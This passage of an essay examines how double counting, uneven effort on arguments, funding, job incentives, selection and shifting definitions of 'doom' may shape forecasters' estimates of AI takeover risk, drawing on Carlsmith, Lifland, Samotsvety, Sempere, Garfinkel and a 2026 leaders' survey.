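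Colleagues who have checked the report can still give her a reason to raise her estimate. Suppose the report should multiply her odds by 4, taking her from 5% to 17%, if its reasoning is sound, but there is an even chance that it has a fatal flaw and should leave her at 5%. Her estimate should then be halfway between the two, or about 11%. If her colleagues look hard for the flaw and don't find one, she might become 90% sure that the reasoning is sound, and her estimate should rise to 16%. However many colleagues check the report, this can't justify an estimate above 17%, because that is what her estimate should be if she is certain the reasoning is sound.

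Some forecasters try to prevent double counting by stating their independent impressions separately from the estimates they reach after deferring to others. This stops people from copying each other's conclusions unnoticed, but their impressions can still rely on the same sources. If five people read the same report and form their views separately, they can all repeat its mistakes.

Lifland gave his fellow forecasters' views a little weight in his 35% estimate. They had formed those views by discussing Carlsmith's report, which was already the largest input to his estimate, so he may have counted some evidence twice, though probably not much.

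He relied more on other people's views when he estimated an 80% chance of transformative AI by 2100. He had his own arguments, such as that AI was already speeding up AI research a little. But he also noted that most reviewers of Carlsmith's report put the chance of advanced AI by 2070 above 50%, and that many of the most reasonable people who had studied the subject gave at least a 67% chance by 2100. He acknowledged that selection might have affected who those people were. If he had used 50% for the timelines step, which he called a conservative lower bound, his estimate of takeover would have been 22%.

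Readers of the published estimates can double count more easily than Lifland did if they treat Carlsmith's figure of more than 10%, Lifland's 35% and Samotsvety's 25% as three independent opinions. Lifland used Carlsmith's six steps, most of the Samotsvety forecasters had read Carlsmith's report, and Lifland was one of the eleven people who contributed to the 25%.

### Hearing more arguments for one side

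In his January 2023 essay, Sempere argued that people had put more effort into finding and spreading arguments for high AI risk than into arguments against it. If he was right, a forecaster could fairly weigh every argument she heard and still overestimate the risk.

For example, suppose there are ten good arguments on each side, and each one changes the odds by a factor of 1.2. Someone who started at 5% and heard all twenty would stay at 5%. But a worried community might find eight of the arguments for high risk and only three of those against. A newcomer who started at 5% and heard these eleven would multiply her odds by 1.2⁵, or about 2.5, and end up at nearly 12%. She couldn't discover the problem by checking the arguments one at a time, because all eleven are good. She would have to ask how many more arguments against high risk the community would have found if it had searched equally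 hard for them.

The imbalance can grow because people stop listening at different points. Suppose 1,000 people hear a five-step case for high risk, and at each step 80% of those still listening accept it. Only 328 will accept the whole case. The other 672 will have left at five different steps, each for a reason that 80% of the people who considered that step found unconvincing. The believers will feel very secure despite being a minority of the original audience, because everyone still listening at the end agrees with them and each sceptic's objection looks weak to most people who considered it.

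The people who leave also have little reason to spend years improving their objections. Someone who thinks AI takeover is a silly idea will usually work on something else, so nobody may ever write the best version of the sceptical case.

However, all of this would also happen if the risk were high. Good arguments are easier to find for a round Earth than for a flat one, and the people who have studied the question longest nearly all agree that it is round, but the imbalance doesn't make their agreement suspicious. An uneven supply of arguments is a reason to give less weight to agreement among insiders, but it isn't evidence that the risk is low. A forecaster who discovers the imbalance should therefore move back towards her earlier estimate, but not below it.

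One way to reduce this problem is to have skilled people hear the whole case whether or not the opening persuades them. The adversarial collaboration and Samotsvety's reading of Carlsmith's report came closest to this, with different results. The sceptics in the collaboration barely moved, while even the Samotsvety members with less EA background ended up fairly worried. These attempts haven't yet settled how strong the whole case looks to people who hear it.

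Sempere was also uneasy about how the community reasoned, particularly about its long chains of argument built from imperfect concepts. Newcomers learn a group's vocabulary along with its arguments. If that vocabulary doesn't fit the AI systems companies build, everyone who uses it will make related mistakes, and they won't correct those mistakes by agreeing with each other.

If six ideas each have a 90% chance of fitting real systems, and the chances are independent, there is about a 53% chance that all six fit. A forecaster who would put the risk of catastrophe at 35% if they all fit, and at 5% otherwise, should therefore estimate about 21%. This calculation favors Sempere because it treats the whole argument as worthless if any one idea fails. An idea can fit badly and still point to a real danger, and AI could be dangerous in some way that the old concepts left out.

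Sempere admitted that he was largely answering older views. This weakens his objections to particular concepts more than his point about uneven effort, which doesn't depend on how AI works. But the point about uneven effort has become weaker since 2023, because sceptics have published long criticisms, including titotal's examination of the *AI 2027* model, and the adversarial collaboration recorded a sceptical group's best arguments.

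### When talking to colleagues helps

Discussion usually improves forecasts. In the Good Judgment Project, forecasters who worked in teams were more accurate than those who worked alone. John Stuart Mill gave a general reason to expect this: wrong opinions gradually give way to facts and arguments, as long as somebody brings them forward.

The philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes (2023) has defended this view, but she thinks exchanging arguments reliably improves people's beliefs only where circumstances ensure good faith, as in a community of mathematicians. Good faith may not be enough to improve forecasts of AI takeover. Mathematicians can check a proof no matter who wrote it, and the Good Judgment teams found out within months whether they had been right. Colleagues who discuss AI takeover have neither kind of check, so they can argue honestly for years without discovering a shared mistake.

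Friendship can also affect which arguments seem strong. Derek Black grew up in a white nationalist family and gave up the cause at college, after Jewish students offered friendship when most people on campus shunned Black. Black sincerely credits arguments for the change. But someone growing close to a group may start to trust its judgment about which arguments are good, and would still sincerely credit the arguments afterwards.

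In that case the new view was plainly better than the old one, so social influence doesn't always lead people away from the truth. A forecaster who joins a worried group can't tell from her memory of being persuaded whether the same arguments would have persuaded her if she had heard them from strangers.

### Jobs, money and audiences

Funders interested in AI risk have paid for some of the main work on it by skilled forecasters. Open Philanthropy helped pay for INFER and funded the adversarial collaboration, where it also had a say in choosing the concerned participants and the reading list. The FTX Foundation asked for some of Samotsvety's 2022 forecasts.

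These facts show that funders helped decide which questions forecasters studied, but not that they influenced the answers. Most of INFER's questions were unrelated to AI catastrophe, and the collaboration Open Philanthropy funded still published the sceptics' very low estimates.

A job can affect estimates more directly. A forecaster whose job is to reduce AI risk may lose her main reason for doing it if she cuts her estimate of AI takeover from 25% to 1%, while one who works on elections could make the same cut and carry on as before. The prospect of that loss can make the lower estimate harder to accept, even for someone who is neither greedy nor dishonest.

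Even if every worker ignores this incentive, people who become less worried may leave. Suppose ten colleagues all start at 20%. After a year of study, five have risen to 30% and five have fallen to 10%, so the average is still 20%. If three of those who fell then leave, the average among the remaining seven is about 24%. A newcomer who defers to her colleagues will then adopt the higher estimate only because those three left.

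Audiences may have a similar effect, because a 35% chance of AI takeover is bigger news than a 0.1% chance. Outsiders may hear mostly from worried forecasters for that reason alone.

Critics receive some rewards, such as Lifland's payment to titotal. Skilled people may also be able to disagree with their employers without losing much. In February 2026, leaders in AI safety broadly agreed that their field lacked talent more than money, and an organisation that struggles to hire has a reason to keep a good forecaster who dissents.

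People in the debate describe social pressure in both directions. Some say sceptics in EA circles pretend to take the danger more seriously than they do, while others say worried people sound calmer in public than they feel. Both could be true, since the two groups speak to different audiences.

### Risks that are hard to study

Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, offers a different explanation for why people who study existential risks worry so much about AI. He thinks that when people first hear about a possible threat to humanity, it can be reasonable to give it roughly a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe by default. Understanding the threat much better would have about a 90% chance of making them less worried. But for some threats, they can't reach that understanding, so their estimate stays near 10%.

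Suppose a group starts with ten unrelated dangers at 10% each and studies five of them thoroughly. Its estimates for four or five of these will probably fall close to zero. The group will then worry mainly about the five dangers it understands least, without having learned anything about them.

Garfinkel compares AI with climate change. Climate researchers have models they can reasonably claim are valid, and records of the effects of earlier temperature changes. People who study misaligned AI have had to rely on loose analogies, abstract arguments with ambiguous terms, and the behaviour of current systems, which may be very different from later ones. They also have one example of evolution producing intelligence, but evolution differs from AI development in important ways. He concludes that even if the risk is fairly small, it is hard to see how anyone could become confident that it is.

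He doesn't think this makes the worry irrational. Someone can consistently believe that clearer thinking would probably show AI risk to be no big deal and still worry about it more than about other risks. She can't yet rule out that clearer thinking would make her much more worried. A forecaster in this position should expect her estimate to fall if the subject becomes easier to study.

This explains why an estimate might stay at 10%, but not why it would rise from 5% to 35%, so it fits Sempere's estimate better than Lifland's. It could produce a rise if a newcomer adopted her colleagues' starting point. Garfinkel's impression is that some people begin near 50% because they ask how the world would look different if AI weren't going to kill everyone. He starts low and wants arguments to raise his estimate. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2 raises a 5% estimate to 9.5% and a 50% estimate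 to 67%, so most of the remaining gap comes from the different starting points.

A low starting point can be just as poorly supported. Garfinkel quotes a warning that when someone calculates a tiny probability of catastrophe, the chance of a hidden flaw in the analysis may be much larger than the calculated probability. For example, suppose a sceptic calculates a 0.1% risk but thinks there is a 5% chance that her analysis is badly wrong, in which case the risk would be 10%. Her overall estimate should be about 0.6%, mostly because she might be wrong.

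### When "doom" covers more outcomes

A community can also raise its members' estimates by changing what the words mean. Garfinkel observes that discussions of AI risk once tended to focus on AI quickly wiping out humanity, but increasingly refer to humanity "losing control of its future", which is much vaguer. He points out that people have arguably never had such control, since nobody decided that farming would replace hunting and gathering, or that large states and slavery would follow.

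He suggests some clearer versions of the worry. People might have unusually little influence over their own lives, or be unusually unhappy with the world they live in. Humanity might also miss a rare chance to coordinate and choose its future. He notes that all three could happen even if AI systems did roughly what their users wanted, so a forecaster who includes them in "doom" will give a higher number without becoming more worried about misaligned AI.

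A forecaster's estimate can change because they define the outcome differently, even if their beliefs about the world stay the same. Such a change is neither learning nor absorption, and it may explain part of the difference between Wildeford's two estimates.

### Do newcomers drift towards the average?

If absorption were strong, the estimates of forecasters who joined the field would move towards the field's average and become more alike. A survey from February 2026 gives a rough idea of that average. Before the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in AI safety and work on existential risk, attendees estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Fifty-nine agreed to make their answers public.

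The median was 25% and the mean was 34%. Half of the answers were between 14% and 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%. These estimates cover all causes, not only AI, and one respondent was thinking mainly of dangers such as nuclear war. The median for AI takeover alone would presumably be somewhat lower.

Wildeford's published estimates look the most like drift. His 14% in July 2023 would have put him at the 25th percentile of the summit group, and his range of 20% to 30% in June 2025 includes the group's median. But nobody asked the summit group the same question in 2023, so its members' estimates may have changed too. Wildeford's two estimates may also use different definitions.

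Lifland's 2022 estimate of 35% was above the summit group's 2026 median, so drifting towards the group would have lowered it. Sempere had spent years around the same arguments and ended up at about 10%, lower than the estimates of at least three quarters of the group. Absorbing the community's views may have affected both forecasters, but it didn't make their estimates converge.

The summit estimates also vary widely. The highest implies odds about 360 times those of the lowest, nearly the same ratio as within Samotsvety. A group of 59 would normally contain more extreme opinions than a group of eleven, so the leaders may agree somewhat more than the Samotsvety forecasters did. But years of work in the same field clearly haven't led them to one estimate.

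Some estimates also appear to agree only by coincidence. One AI safety researcher who commented on the survey put the chance of AI takeover at about 35%, the same number as Lifland's. But the researcher's estimate covered the next ten years, while Lifland's covered the rest of the century.

More strikingly, none of the 59 gave less than 5%, while the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration all finished at 2% or less on a narrower question. Absorption could explain this gap if newcomers with very low estimates raised them after joining, but so could selection, just as easily, because people who think the risk is 0.1% rarely become leaders in reducing it.

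The leaders agreed much more about timelines. They estimated when AI would be able to do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. Half of their median dates were between 2031 and 2036. In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers in autumn 2023, the middle half of the median dates for full automation ran from about 2045 to after 2120. Full automation is a harder milestone, and AI improved a lot between the surveys, but the difference in spread is still large.

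Absorption might explain why the leaders' timelines are so similar. They may also follow the same measurements of AI progress closely, and people who expect AGI in a hundred years are unlikely to make AI safety their career. But the leaders don't seem to hold one shared set of views. Those who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher risk estimates, but the correlation was only −0.25, so timelines account for about 6% of the variation.

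One critic saw signs of an echo chamber in how the survey was done. The organisers had invited people partly because they shared a broad outlook, then recommended memos by prominent members of the same community, some of which argued for more work on people using AI to seize power. In the survey, attendees said that this problem deserved more resources. An organiser replied that many had probably answered before reading the memos, and that attendees' votes soon decided which memos got the most attention. The dispute was about priorities rather than risk estimates, but it shows how hard it is to measure a community's opinion without influencing it.

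The adversarial collaboration roughly shows how much weight forecasters give their peers' opinions. One concerned participant expected to lower their estimate from 30% to 15% if several named alignment researchers halved theirs. In log odds, that expected drop is roughly three times as large as the change in the concerned group's median over eight weeks of debate.

This was one person's guess about a future reaction, so it is weak evidence about forecasters in general.

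### Sceptics have company too

Forecasters who stay out of AI risk work also belong to groups that encourage shared habits, such as starting from how often similar things have happened and distrusting dramatic stories. These habits usually work well on questions about elections and wars, but there are no earlier cases of machines more capable than people, so forecasters have to choose which past events to compare such machines with. If they all learned to make the same choice, their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

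Double counting can lower an estimate as easily as raise one. Suppose the forecaster at 5% has five sceptical friends, and she thinks each would be half as likely to be sceptical if a takeover were coming as if it weren't. If she counts their opinions separately, her estimate will fall to about 0.16%. But if they are all repeating the point that no technology has ended humanity so far, she should count their opinions once and fall only to about 2.6%. The 0.16% figure is close to the sceptical group's median in the adversarial collaboration. The group could have double counted too, but the similarity doesn't mean that it did.

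The reciprocal scoring in the 2022 tournament may have made forecasters pay more attention to their peers. They gave their own probabilities separately, so they had no direct incentive to copy the crowd. But they had to think about what the crowd believed, which makes it harder to form an independent opinion.

AI companies and start-ups give their staff incentives to be optimistic. An employee who comes to believe that the company's products will probably lead to catastrophe may have to choose between keeping the job and acting on that belief. More hopeful employees don't face that choice, so worried people may leave AI companies just as sceptics may leave safety groups.

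Sceptical forecasters can also meet hostility from people worried about AI, as Barnett did after he co-founded Mechanize. This pressures anyone who still wants the community's approval, but it can also push sceptics further towards people who already agree with them.

Some people also resist the views of groups they belong to. In his 2022 essay on why he had hesitated to accept high AI risk, Lifland listed an instinct to be contrarian within EA, and tentatively included it among the reasons that should not affect his estimate. If he was right, being around worried people had for a time made him less willing to accept their conclusion.
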